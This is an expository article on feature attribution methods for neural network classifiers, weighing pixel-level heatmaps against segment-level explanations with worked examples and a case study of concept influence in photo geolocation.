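# Why pixel-wise feature attributions can fail to be interpretable, and what segment-level explanations change

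## How a model's output is divided among its inputs

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "guitar". A signal classifier does the same with a recording, such as one of a heartbeat or a reader's eye movements. In both cases, a neural network computes the scores through far too much arithmetic for anyone to follow. A feature attribution method gives each pixel, or each moment of the recording, a number for how much it contributed to one of the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the result as a vector that distributes credit or blame for the prediction among the inputs.

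These numbers can be drawn in colour over the photograph as a heatmap, which many papers call a saliency map. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) computed heatmaps for a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, and suggested that specialists could use them in borderline cases. In *Bridging the Gap*, a study of eye movements, Krakowczyk, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) repeat the objection that such maps explain little because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. They prefer to report scores for larger, recognisable parts.

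### A model with three inputs

Linear models are the easy case, because their output is a sum. Suppose a picture has three pixels with brightness $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and a model computes the score for some class as

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - 3x_3 + 1.$$

The model outputs 8 for a picture with pixel values 3, 4 and 1. It outputs 1 for a black picture, where every pixel is 0. The picture's contents therefore change the output by 7, and each pixel contributes its weight times the difference between its value and the value for black.

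| Pixel | Weight | Value | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $x_3$ | −3 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | | | | 7 |

Black is the baseline here, the neutral value that replaces an input treated as absent. Several methods need a baseline because they define an input's contribution by comparison with its absence. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame an event on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it. A pixel can't be left out of a network's input, so some value has to take its place.

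The choice of value can change the scores a good deal. If black is replaced with a grey of 2 in every pixel, the model's output for the all-grey picture happens to be 1 again, so there is still 7 to divide, but the scores are now 2, 2 and 3. Both sets of scores are calculated correctly, but the third pixel counts against the class when compared with black and in favour of it when compared with grey, because the pixel is darker than the grey and its weight is negative.

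Sarpong and Commey's list of common baselines includes zeros, the average of the data, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's score is close to zero, and use a black image for object recognition. A black baseline has a known defect, which Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate with a black camera in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). The camera's pixels equal the baseline, so a method that multiplies by the distance from the baseline gives them zero attribution, however much the model relies on them. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) raises the possibility that no single baseline suits all inputs.

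### Five formulas and a coarse map

A neural network is not a sum. The effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, and researchers have found several ways to divide the output all the same. The oldest tool is the gradient:

$$s_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient for pixel $i$ is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel alone becomes very slightly brighter. It needs no baseline. In the three-pixel model, the gradients are the weights, 2, 1 and −3. They add up to 0, and the third is the largest in size although that pixel contributed least. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) explain the discrepancy in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*: a gradient shows what change would make a picture more or less like a car, not which parts of the picture are evidence for a car. The gradient also fails where the output has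 levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a network with one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input gets no credit for the rise.

Their remedy is Integrated Gradients, where $x'$ is the baseline:

$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

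The method averages a pixel's gradient over a series of pictures that change gradually from the baseline to the real picture, then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. The input to the one-input network now gets a score of 1, because the series covers the slope as well as the plateau. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Using 20 to 300 steps usually brings the sum within 5 per cent of the exact integral.

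Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, work backwards from the output instead. In its basic form their rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j.$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the share $R_j$ of each unit $j$ among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $x_i w_{ij}$, where $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. The constant $b_j$ added to these contributions also absorbs part of the share. Apart from what the constants absorb, the total stays the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. In the three-pixel model, the output of 8 is divided into 6, 4 and −3 for the pixels and 1 for the constant. The method needs no second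 image for comparison, but it does have a built-in neutral point, an output of zero.

Occlusion is the most direct of the methods:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

The score is the drop in output after the baseline replaces part $i$ of the picture. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs to test whether a classifier located the object or relied on its surroundings. The part is rarely a single pixel. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021), a study of networks that search telescope images, reports that one pixel has a negligible effect on the classification. The researchers blacked out rings and discs instead.

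Occlusion removes one part from an otherwise complete picture. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, also covers the cases in which other parts are missing:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of input $i$ is the average rise in the model's output when $i$ is added, over all the orders in which one could add the $n$ inputs in the full set $N$. The output when only the inputs in $S$ are present is written $v(S)$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought six existing methods under one definition and used results from game theory to show that these values are the only solution with certain desirable properties. The values are slow to compute. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that working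 through even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Practitioners therefore sample a few orders, and for photographs they usually score groups of pixels. Larger units thus came into use partly to save computing time, whether or not people find them easier to read.

With a black baseline, every formula here except the gradient gives 6, 4 and −3 for the three-pixel model, but the formulas disagree on more complex models. For example, suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to the first input, while the Shapley value gives each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Occlusion gives 1 to each input, since hiding either one brings the output to zero, so its attributions add up to 2 even though the output changed by only 1. Attribution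 methods also disagree on real networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method of the same name that scores coarse regions of an image instead of individual pixels. The late layers of an image network produce a stack of small grids, and each cell of a grid responds to patterns in some area of the image. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 such grids of 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its cells, adds the weighted grids together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The heatmap looks smooth, but for ResNet-50 it is enlarged from only 49 values. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that a cell can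 depend on much more of the image than the patch it colours.

### Explanation units

An explanation unit is the smallest part of the input that gets its own score in the explanation shown to the reader. The same photograph or signal can be divided into different kinds of unit. The examples in the table are a 224-by-224-pixel picture of a cat on a sofa and five seconds of eye tracking at 1,000 measurements a second.

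| Input | Unit | Where its borders come from | Number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Pixel | The camera | 50,176 |
| Photograph | Square patch | A regular grid, here of 16 by 16 pixels | 196 |
| Photograph | Superpixel | Similar colour among neighbouring pixels | Perhaps 50, by choice |
| Photograph | Object | Outlines of the cat, the sofa and the wall | 3 |
| Signal | Time point | The recording device | 5,000 |
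| Signal | Equal slice | The clock, here every tenth of a second | 50 |
| Signal | Event | The start and end of each jump or rest of the eye | Varies with the recording |

A segment is any unit larger than a pixel or time point. A grid of squares can cut through objects, and the size of the squares affects the result. *Grad-CAM* reports occlusion maps with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settles on 35 as a good compromise between sharp and smooth. Superpixels follow visible edges, but the software that finds them has no information about what objects are present, so it may split one cat into ten pieces. Object outlines require a person or a second model that recognises objects, and they can leave gaps. Mucsányi and colleagues note that outlines of countable things omit sky, road and pavement, and hold that the segments should together cover the whole image.

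Krakowczyk and colleagues mention two ways to score a segment. Pooling scores individual pixels or time points, then combines the scores within each segment by adding them, averaging them or counting how many of the highest scores fall inside it. Direct segment scoring hides or shows whole segments and scores each by the change in the model's output. For a linear model, adding the pixel scores gives the same result as scoring the segment directly. In the example, pixels 1 and 2 have scores of 6 and 4, which add up to 10. Turning both pixels black lowers the output from 8 to −2, also a change of 10.

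Pooling pixel scores and scoring a group of pixels directly can give completely different results when the pixels duplicate each other. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two pixel values, and both are 1. Hiding either pixel leaves the output at 1, so each has an occlusion score of 0, and pooling these scores gives the pair 0. Hiding both lowers the output to 0, so the pair's direct score is 1. Photographs contain a lot of this duplication, which is one reason covering a single pixel has so little effect.

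Pooling pixel scores into segments can reuse one heatmap with any set of segments, but it carries over every fault of the pixel scores. Summing the scores favours large segments, while averaging them can rank a small segment highest because of a few high-scoring pixels. Scoring segments directly requires new runs of the model for every segmentation, and removing segments leaves large holes that have to be filled with some baseline.

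### Faithfulness and usefulness to a person

Faithfulness, which Mucsányi and colleagues call soundness, is how well an explanation matches what the model uses, whether or not a person understands it. Samek and colleagues show the difference by comparing heatmaps for a handwritten 3. One heatmap highlights the entire digit, which is easy to read but useless as an explanation, because it does not show what distinguishes the 3 from an 8 or a 9. Part of the evidence for a 3 is the blank area on the left, where an 8 or a 9 would have a stroke. A method that gives scores only to objects would leave this evidence out, because the blank area belongs to no object.

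Nobody can check faithfulness by eye. If a heatmap for "cat" highlights the sofa, the method may have failed, or the model may really rely on sofas. The usual check is a perturbation test. The tester ranks the inputs by score, alters them one after another from the highest score down, and measures how much the output changes. A steep early fall counts in favour of the method. Bach and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten threes and fours by inverting the brightness of pixels. The score for the correct digit fell quickly when they inverted high-scoring pixels outside the strokes, which confirms that blank areas mattered to that network. Samek and four colleagues extended the test to regions of colour photographs. On three large collections, layer-wise relevance propagation, which all five had helped introduce in an earlier paper, did better than gradients and an older technique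 called deconvolution.

However, the output can fall for more than one reason. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered pictures can look unnatural, so the score may drop simply because the training data contained nothing like them. Mucsányi and colleagues report an example from research on "missingness bias". Whichever parts of a flatworm photograph the experimenters removed, a ResNet-50 misclassified it, as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. The crossword answer came when they removed parts at random, which left a pattern of blanks resembling a crossword. Testers therefore often compare their results with a control that removes pixels at random. Direct segment scoring already measures the effect of hiding segments, so a perturbation test that hides the same segments with the same filler largely repeats the measurement that produced the scores.

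Testing whether an explanation is useful requires experiments with people. Mucsányi and colleagues, following Doshi-Velez and Kim, distinguish simple tasks, such as choosing the better of two explanations, from real ones, such as repairing code, where the test is whether programmers do better with an explanation. Preference alone is weak evidence that an explanation is useful. A method called Guided Backpropagation became popular for its crisp outlines of objects, but the outlines stayed nearly the same after researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers. Plain gradients, by contrast, give the exact effect of tiny changes to the input, but their maps are so noisy that a viewer often cannot find the object in them.

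## The case for and against reading pixel scores as an explanation

### Where the objection comes from

Bach and colleagues used the phrase "pixel-wise explanations" in the title of their 2015 paper. They intended their heatmaps for a human expert, who could check intuitively whether a decision was sound and pick out regions for closer study. They considered how best to draw the maps outside the paper's scope.

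Eight years later, Krakowczyk and colleagues replied that such maps can fail as explanations because "single pixels are not inherently interpretable by default". They credit the point to Theiner, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2021), in *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation*, a study of networks that guess where someone took a photograph. In the main text of that study, Theiner and colleagues write only that attribution maps contain a lot of noise and "allow the observer freedom in the interpretation". They do not call single pixels meaningless there, and they grant that people can make sense of the highlighted areas in object recognition. The stronger wording therefore appears to be Krakowczyk and colleagues' own, though they hedge it with "can" and "by default", and in a later passage with "usually".

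Some of the disagreement is about words. Sarpong and Commey define interpretability as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model from its structure. They treat explanation as a broad category that also includes examples and rules, and attribution as the narrow task of dividing one prediction among the inputs. On these definitions, a pixel score can be a correct attribution and still explain very little. The substantive question is whether someone who looks at pixel scores learns why the model gave its output. Critics have given several reasons to doubt it, some much better than others: a pixel means nothing apart from its neighbours, a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is, the scores are noisy, viewers can read their own story into a map, and nobody can take in fifty thousand numbers.

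### A pixel apart from its neighbours

The bluntest objection to pixel scores is in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020), which says that pixels in images and time points in sound are "never influential by themselves", because the information is almost always in edges, textures or frequencies. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on visualizing how image networks work, adds that a pixel's meaning is entangled with that of other pixels, is lost when brightness or contrast changes, and is far removed from a concept such as "labrador".

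This is all true of pixels as inputs but not necessarily of their scores, because a gradient or a relevance score describes what a pixel contributes to one particular picture, with its neighbours in place. A brown pixel means nothing by itself, but a high score for one on the edge of a dog's ear may mean a good deal to someone who can see the ear. Xu and colleagues also kept working with pixels. Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture instead of a black one and gradually sharpens it, so the scores also show the scale of the detail the network relies on. Their network recognised a steel arch bridge from coarse features and a Maltese dog from fine ones.

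A more damaging result comes from *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025), which trains a classifier together with a second network that selects which parts of each picture the classifier may see. When that network selects individual pixels, an evenly spaced scattering of them can be enough for the classifier to work. In the paper's illustration, the selection hides 80 per cent of the picture, and the classifier does about as well as with other masks of the same size. The visible pixels don't show which part of the picture mattered. Vandenhirtz and Vogt therefore select whole regions, arguing that people perceive an object through its parts. Their classifier learned to cope with gaps by training on masked pictures, so an ordinary classifier might do worse with the same pixels. Choosing a small set of pixels is also a different task from scoring all of them, but the result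 does show how much neighbouring pixels duplicate each other.

### Two pixels with the same information

The earlier example of a model that outputs the larger of two pixel values can show which methods this duplication defeats. Call the values of the two neighbouring pixels $a$ and $b$, with a baseline of 0:

$$f(a,b) = \max(a,b).$$

The table gives each method's scores when both pixels are 1, and again when the first pixel is very slightly brighter.

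| Method | $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | $a = 1.001$, $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 0 and 0 | 0.001 and 0 |
| Gradient | Undefined | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.001 and 0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (basic rule, no added constants) | 1 in total; the split depends on the wiring | 1.001 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.501 and 0.5 |
| Occlusion of the pair | 1 | 1.001 |

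When a model outputs the larger of two equal pixel values, occluding either pixel alone leaves the output unchanged, so both pixels score zero even though together they account for the entire output. The gradient is undefined at a tie, so the software needs a rule for assigning it. A winner-takes-all rule credits one pixel and ignores its identical neighbour. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that operations of this kind filled the gradients of the GoogLeNet network with noise and checkerboard patterns. The article's displays instead divide the gradient in proportion to each input's activation, which would give each pixel half the credit in this example.

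The two pixels are tied at every step of the path that Integrated Gradients follows from black to the finished picture, but two properties that Xu and colleagues list still determine their scores. Completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, and symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs that the model treats alike and that have equal values and baselines, so each pixel scores one half. The Shapley values are also one half each, because each pixel raises the output by 1 when it is added first and by 0 when it is added second.

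Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value stop agreeing once the first pixel is even a thousandth brighter than the second. The first pixel is then the brighter of the two along the whole path, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, while the Shapley value hardly changes. Anyone comparing the Integrated Gradients heatmaps from before and after the change would conclude that the second pixel had stopped mattering.

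So duplication is a good argument against hiding pixels one at a time, and a reason to be cautious about gradients, but it doesn't rule out pixels as units. Larger units don't always solve the problem. Hiding the pair works because it hides both pixels, but if the border between two segments ran between them, each segment would again score 0. Similarly, if a photograph shows two guitars and only one is hidden, a classifier may still label it "guitar" because of the other.

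The Shapley value gives each pixel 0.5 whether the model outputs the larger of the two values, the smaller, or their average. Removing one pixel leaves the output unchanged in the first model, reduces it to zero in the second and halves it in the third. Neither the pixel scores nor a single score of 1 for the pair distinguishes these models.

### Where the evidence is, and what it is

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto of open problems in the field, gives the example of a network that classifies a photograph of a 20-year-old as "young adult". The heatmap highlights the teeth but does not show whether the network responded to their whiteness or to the smile. Wojciech Samek, who helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, co-wrote the manifesto, so people who build heatmap methods accept this limit too. *CE-FAM* (2025) likewise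 objects that saliency maps highlight regions and leave the interpretation to the user.

*Cluster Paths* (2025) compares several attribution methods on celebrity portraits. The methods mostly highlighted hair on two portraits that the network classified correctly, and eyes, noses and mouths on two that it misclassified. The paper concludes that pixel attributions can determine where a network looks but not what it attends to "conceptually". Four portraits are far too few to establish the pattern, but the distinction between where and what is sound.

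This objection applies to segments as well as pixels. If someone outlined the mouth, labeled it "teeth" and gave it a single score, the viewer would still not know whether the whiteness or the smile had counted. An explanation has to name a property as well as a place. Kim and colleagues argued for this in their 2018 paper on concept activation vectors, which relate a network's internal activity to ideas that people have words for, such as stripes. Their reasoning was that image classifiers start from low-level features, while people think in higher-level concepts. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a different method for heart recordings. They describe each part of a heartbeat by readable features, such as the height and width of a spike, and score those features.

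A viewer can also misread a map without knowing which question it is meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a husky. Highlighted fur helps explain why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", but is irrelevant to why it classified the image as a dog rather than a cat. A caption can state the question, but a different question may need different scores.

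### Noise and the viewer's freedom

The oldest practical complaint about pixel scores is that they are noisy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still calls raw pixel-level maps noisy before moving on to the coarser Grad-CAM. For time series, the review *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2021) describes high scores directly beside irrelevant moments. Experts and beginners both expect a model to have learned patterns over time, not individual moments, so they understand little from such a map.

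Better methods reduce the noise. SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the input, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Despite their doubts about noise, Theiner and colleagues based their own analysis on pixel scores from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad. They used 5 noisy copies instead of 20 and saw no major change in the results. Some spurious spots come from the baseline. Xu and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients with a random-noise baseline highlighted areas outside the starfish in a photograph. They attribute this to the baseline, which added features that the photograph did not contain.

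However, smoothing may remove accurate detail. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2021), in *SWAG*, point to adversarial examples, pictures in which changing a small number of pixels is enough to make a network fail. A jagged map may accurately describe a network that is so sensitive to a few pixels.

Menadjiev and colleagues conflate two of the objections. They write, "A single timestep is not a semantic unit", and conclude that scores for single timesteps are therefore noisy and unstable. This does not follow, because a method could produce perfectly smooth and stable scores for every timestep without making any timestep more meaningful.

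Theiner and colleagues also worried about how freely viewers can interpret the maps. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of heatmaps for networks that detect AI-generated pictures, observes that papers in that area typically show only a few maps as illustration, so readers cannot tell whether a map is informative or the method tends to highlight certain places regardless. Showing more maps and including a proper control would help with this, but scoring larger units than pixels would not.

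Segment names can even mislead. In Theiner and colleagues' results, the segment "sky" had a surprisingly large influence on the network's guesses about location. Someone who saw only that label might think the network was using weather or light. After looking at individual photographs, the researchers concluded that it was using the outlines of buildings and mountain peaks against the sky. The segmentation had assigned some of the pixels along those outlines to the wrong segment.

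### Fifty thousand scores

Scoring every pixel produces more numbers than anyone could read. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic unit of an explanation a "cognitive chunk". Hartley and colleagues adopt the term and argue that one pixel is too small a chunk to make a decision comprehensible. They consider the 7-by-7 grid behind a Grad-CAM map too coarse, because such large chunks can be inaccurate or misleading. Their method starts with about 300 superpixels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also calls for explanations on a "human scale", and notes that even the few hundred channels in one layer of a network can overwhelm a user. It acknowledges that any grouping loses information.

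The sheer number of pixel scores is a weaker objection to heatmaps than it seems, because people view a heatmap as a picture rather than reading it score by score. They take in the photograph underneath at a glance, though it has just as many pixels. A list of 300 superpixel scores would also be too long to make sense of. Hartley and colleagues offer little evidence that regions are easier to understand, and infer it from the popularity of region-based methods. They avoided tests with people, partly because such tests are open to confirmation bias. That is a fair reason to measure faithfulness by machine, but it leaves their claim about human understanding untested.

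### What fine scores can find

The first argument for pixel scores is that viewers group the pixels themselves. Bach and colleagues show heatmaps with high scores on a rooster's comb and some of its feathers, and on a black widow spider's red spots. Viewers can recognise the comb without an outline around it. Hartley and colleagues favour regions, but concede that pixel scores identify the pixels important to a network most precisely.

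Pixel scores can also reveal evidence that nobody thought to list. Longo and colleagues describe a classifier that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that often appeared on them. A segmentation into horse, rider, grass and fence would merge the watermark with whatever lay behind it, and a high score for "grass" would suggest that the network relied on fields. The blank areas in handwritten digits are another example. Bach and colleagues found a third in a photograph of a tabby cat, where part of the road surface scored highly, apparently because its colour and texture resembled fur. They chose not to judge their heatmaps by how well they matched object outlines, since areas outside the object may contain valid evidence for the classification.

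Small evidence matters most in very large images. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) warn that hiding large areas may miss small but relevant details, while hiding small areas takes too many runs of the model. Their method searches in stages and refines only the regions that influence the prediction. On gigapixel whole-slide images, it needs a median of 176 runs. The size of the regions depends on the model's response rather than on a list of objects, so they end up small where the evidence is small.

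Segment-level explanations rely on an assumption that *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) states explicitly, that all pixels in a superpixel have the same effect on the model. The paper considers this reasonable because such pixels often belong to the same object, but the network may divide the scene differently. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) compared standard superpixels with segments derived from the networks' activations. The standard superpixels followed visible edges too closely, and many covered the background or details such as a car's door handle. In one photograph, the activation-based segments joined a person to nearby wheels, which were more relevant to the prediction.

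Large units can also inflate a method's test scores. The "pointing game" checks whether the highest-scoring place in a heatmap lies inside the outline of the right object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that for superpixel methods this place is a region of hundreds to thousands of pixels, and that a common version of the test counts a hit if any one of them falls inside the outline. The paper instead tested a single pixel drawn at random from the top region, which removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that hide combinations of superpixels and fit a simple model to the results.

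The defence of pixel scores assumes an alert viewer, because a heatmap exposes a watermark only to someone who notices the bright corner and recognises what is printed there. But researchers don't have to use pixels throughout. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) notes that the scored features in an attribution may be groups such as superpixels or time windows. A researcher can use pixel scores to look for unexpected features and then report the findings in named units.

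### Photographs and signals

Much of the defence depends on the data being photographs. Longo and colleagues contrast the horse with a multi-channel recording, such as readings from several sensors. When the horse is dark and the watermark bright, a viewer sees at once that something is wrong. The same kind of map over a recording can be much harder to understand, and they describe the "interpretation gap" as far larger. Krakowczyk and colleagues also expect the problem to grow with the number of channels.

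One difficulty is that scores are harder to display on a recording than on a photograph. Schlegel and Keim note that a heatmap can be laid over a photograph, with each score on its pixel and the picture still visible. A recording is usually drawn as a thin line. Some researchers have replaced the line with coloured dots, but later dots cover earlier ones. Others have coloured the line itself, which can make parts of it hard to see. Coloured bands behind the line keep it visible, but the bands dominate the plot and non-experts need time to read it. One team left out the signal and drew only the scores, and even specialists struggled to explain some of the patterns. Schlegel and Keim would rather show non-experts a slightly altered recording that changes the model's output.

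The other difficulty is recognizing which part of the input a score falls on. Menadjiev and colleagues illustrate it with a single heartbeat, which a cardiologist reads as a P-wave, a sharp spike called the QRS complex, and a T-wave. The statement "sample 137 was important" gives the location of the evidence but not its clinical meaning. The researchers mark two samples with exactly the same height in different parts of the beat, and argue that people cannot tell them apart by looking at single timesteps. This is true of the bare values, but on a plotted trace a cardiologist would see immediately that one sample is on the spike and the other is elsewhere. Most other people would see two points on a wiggly line. The difference between images and signals is thus partly one of training, since nearly everyone can divide a photograph into objects by eye, while few people can do the same for a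 heartbeat, and fewer still for a recording of eye movements.

### Scores and pictures of scores

Xu and colleagues remark that people almost always see the scores for images and sound as pictures, and that the quality of the explanation depends on the quality of the drawing. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* that naive drawings may misrepresent the scores and can mislead. Suppose one stray pixel scores 100 and 200 pixels on a cat's ear score 10 each. If full red stands for the highest score, the ear almost disappears, although it holds 2,000 of the 2,100 points. Using full red for every score of 10 or more makes the ear solid red. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) write in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* that researchers still poorly understand how such design choices affect what people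 perceive.

Some objections to pixel scores are about how the scores are drawn, and others are about the scores themselves. Drawing the same numbers differently would often solve the problem of having too many scores to take in. It would also leave viewers less room to invent a story, particularly with a colour key, a stated question and more than a handful of examples. It would not fix noise or the credit lost to duplicated pixels, which are faults in the scores. It also would not show which property of a location mattered, because a score only attaches a number to the location, however large that location is.

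The dispute takes its wording from the objection that a single pixel has no meaning of its own. This objection is harder to decide for either side, because it depends on whether the viewer can read the input. In a photograph, the display shows each score among the neighbouring pixels that give the pixel its meaning, so the viewer can interpret it. For a signal the viewer can't read, showing scores for single moments doesn't provide that meaning, and someone who knows the signal has to define the units.

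## Photo geolocation: counting the top-scoring pixels in each kind of object

### Why nobody has an answer key

Anyone can roughly check whether a heatmap for "cat" falls on the cat. Theiner and colleagues studied networks that guess where on Earth someone took a photograph, and heatmaps for that task are harder to check. A viewer who sees a hillside highlighted in red usually can't tell whether such hillsides are good evidence for northern Spain. Most people are bad at the task. On a standard set of 237 photographs, human guesses were within 200 km of the right place only 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for the networks.

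In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) asked three top players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street-level pictures, to write down the evidence for their guesses. Two named the right country about 97 per cent of the time, and the third 90 per cent. They cited infrastructure such as poles and bollards most often, followed by vegetation and architecture. But when the researchers compared two players' reasons for the same picture, agreement averaged about 57 out of 100, while a paraphrase of a player's own list scored 98. The players wrote down only the clues they needed, so two lists could differ without either being wrong, but neither was a complete reference for checking a heatmap. A network may also use clues that no player has noticed.

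Asking a model for its reasons does not solve the problem. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, report big improvements in how well chatbots locate photographs. Several of the 2025 models that Talreja and colleagues tested named the right country about nine times in ten, but no model they tested scored above 44 for agreement with the players' reasons.

### From a heatmap to one number per object

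Theiner and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 trained on 4.7 million photographs from Flickr. The network predicts where a photograph was taken by classifying it into areas of the globe, using about 15,600 areas at three levels of detail. They ran it on 25,600 other photographs and computed pixel scores for the area it predicted, whether or not the prediction was correct.

They used Integrated Gradients with a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the scores before averaging them over noisy copies of the image. Squaring removes the sign, so a pixel that counts strongly against the chosen area ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it.

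A second network divided each photograph into named segments. It had learned 150 labels, some for objects, such as "person" and "car", and some for parts of a scene, such as "sky" and "mountain". The researchers then took the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, about 2 per cent of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, and counted how many fell in each segment. Finally, they divided each segment's share of those pixels by its share of the picture's area:

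$$\mathrm{ci}(s) = \frac{|M_s \cap E_k|\,/\,k}{|M_s|\,/\,(wh)}$$

Here $M_s$ is the set of pixels in segment $s$, $E_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels, and $w$ and $h$ are the picture's width and height. Theiner and colleagues call the result concept influence, and Krakowczyk and colleagues later applied it to eye movements.

Suppose a tower covers 10 per cent of a picture and contains 300 of the top 1,000 pixels. Its concept influence is 0.3 divided by 0.1, which is 3, so top-scoring pixels are three times as dense on the tower as in the whole picture. If these pixels were spread evenly, the tower would contain about 100 of them and a sky covering 60 per cent of the picture would contain about 600, and both would score 1. Without the division by area, large segments would usually rank first just because of their size.

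Concept influence only compares parts of the same picture. In the example, the other 90 per cent of the picture contains 700 of the top pixels and scores 0.78. One segment can score above 1 only if the rest of the picture scores below 1. A segment's highest possible score depends on its size. A sky covering 60 per cent of the picture can't score above 1.67 even if it contains all 1,000 top pixels, while a segment covering 5 per cent can reach 20. Theiner and colleagues leave out segments covering less than 5 per cent of the picture, which they assume are irrelevant or noisy. In a picture of this size, 5 per cent is about 2,500 pixels, or a square 50 pixels wide.

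### Towers, roads and window panes

The researchers grouped the photographs by how far the guess was from the true location and took the median score for each kind of segment.

| Segment | Error under 25 km | 25 to 750 km | 750 to 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 1.51 | 0.73 | 1.58 |
| Sky | 1.29 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| Building | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Mountain | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Window pane | 1.04 | 1.74 | 2.13 |
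| Person | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Tree | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Grass | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Road | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the most accurate group, a typical road contained only about a fourteenth as many top-scoring pixels as it would if they were spread evenly across the photograph. Theiner and colleagues find this reasonable because roads and grass look similar all over the world, while towers, buildings and mountains can identify a place. The figure for towers in that group comes from only 58 photographs, compared with 2,114 for sky.

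Window panes, people and trees score higher as the error grows. The researchers conclude that these objects matter more for rough estimates, when a photograph offers few precise clues. But the network may also have guessed 2,000 km out because it relied on a window. The groups also contain different kinds of photograph. People take up at least 5 per cent of the picture in 1,223 photographs in the most accurate group and 2,218 in the least accurate, while for sky the number falls from 2,114 to 1,518. The analysis excludes guesses more than 2,500 km out, which make up about 43 per cent of the total.

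Brightness may account for some of the high scores. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives dark pixels low scores, as in the black camera example, so it would tend to score the sky and sunlit windows higher than dark tarmac.

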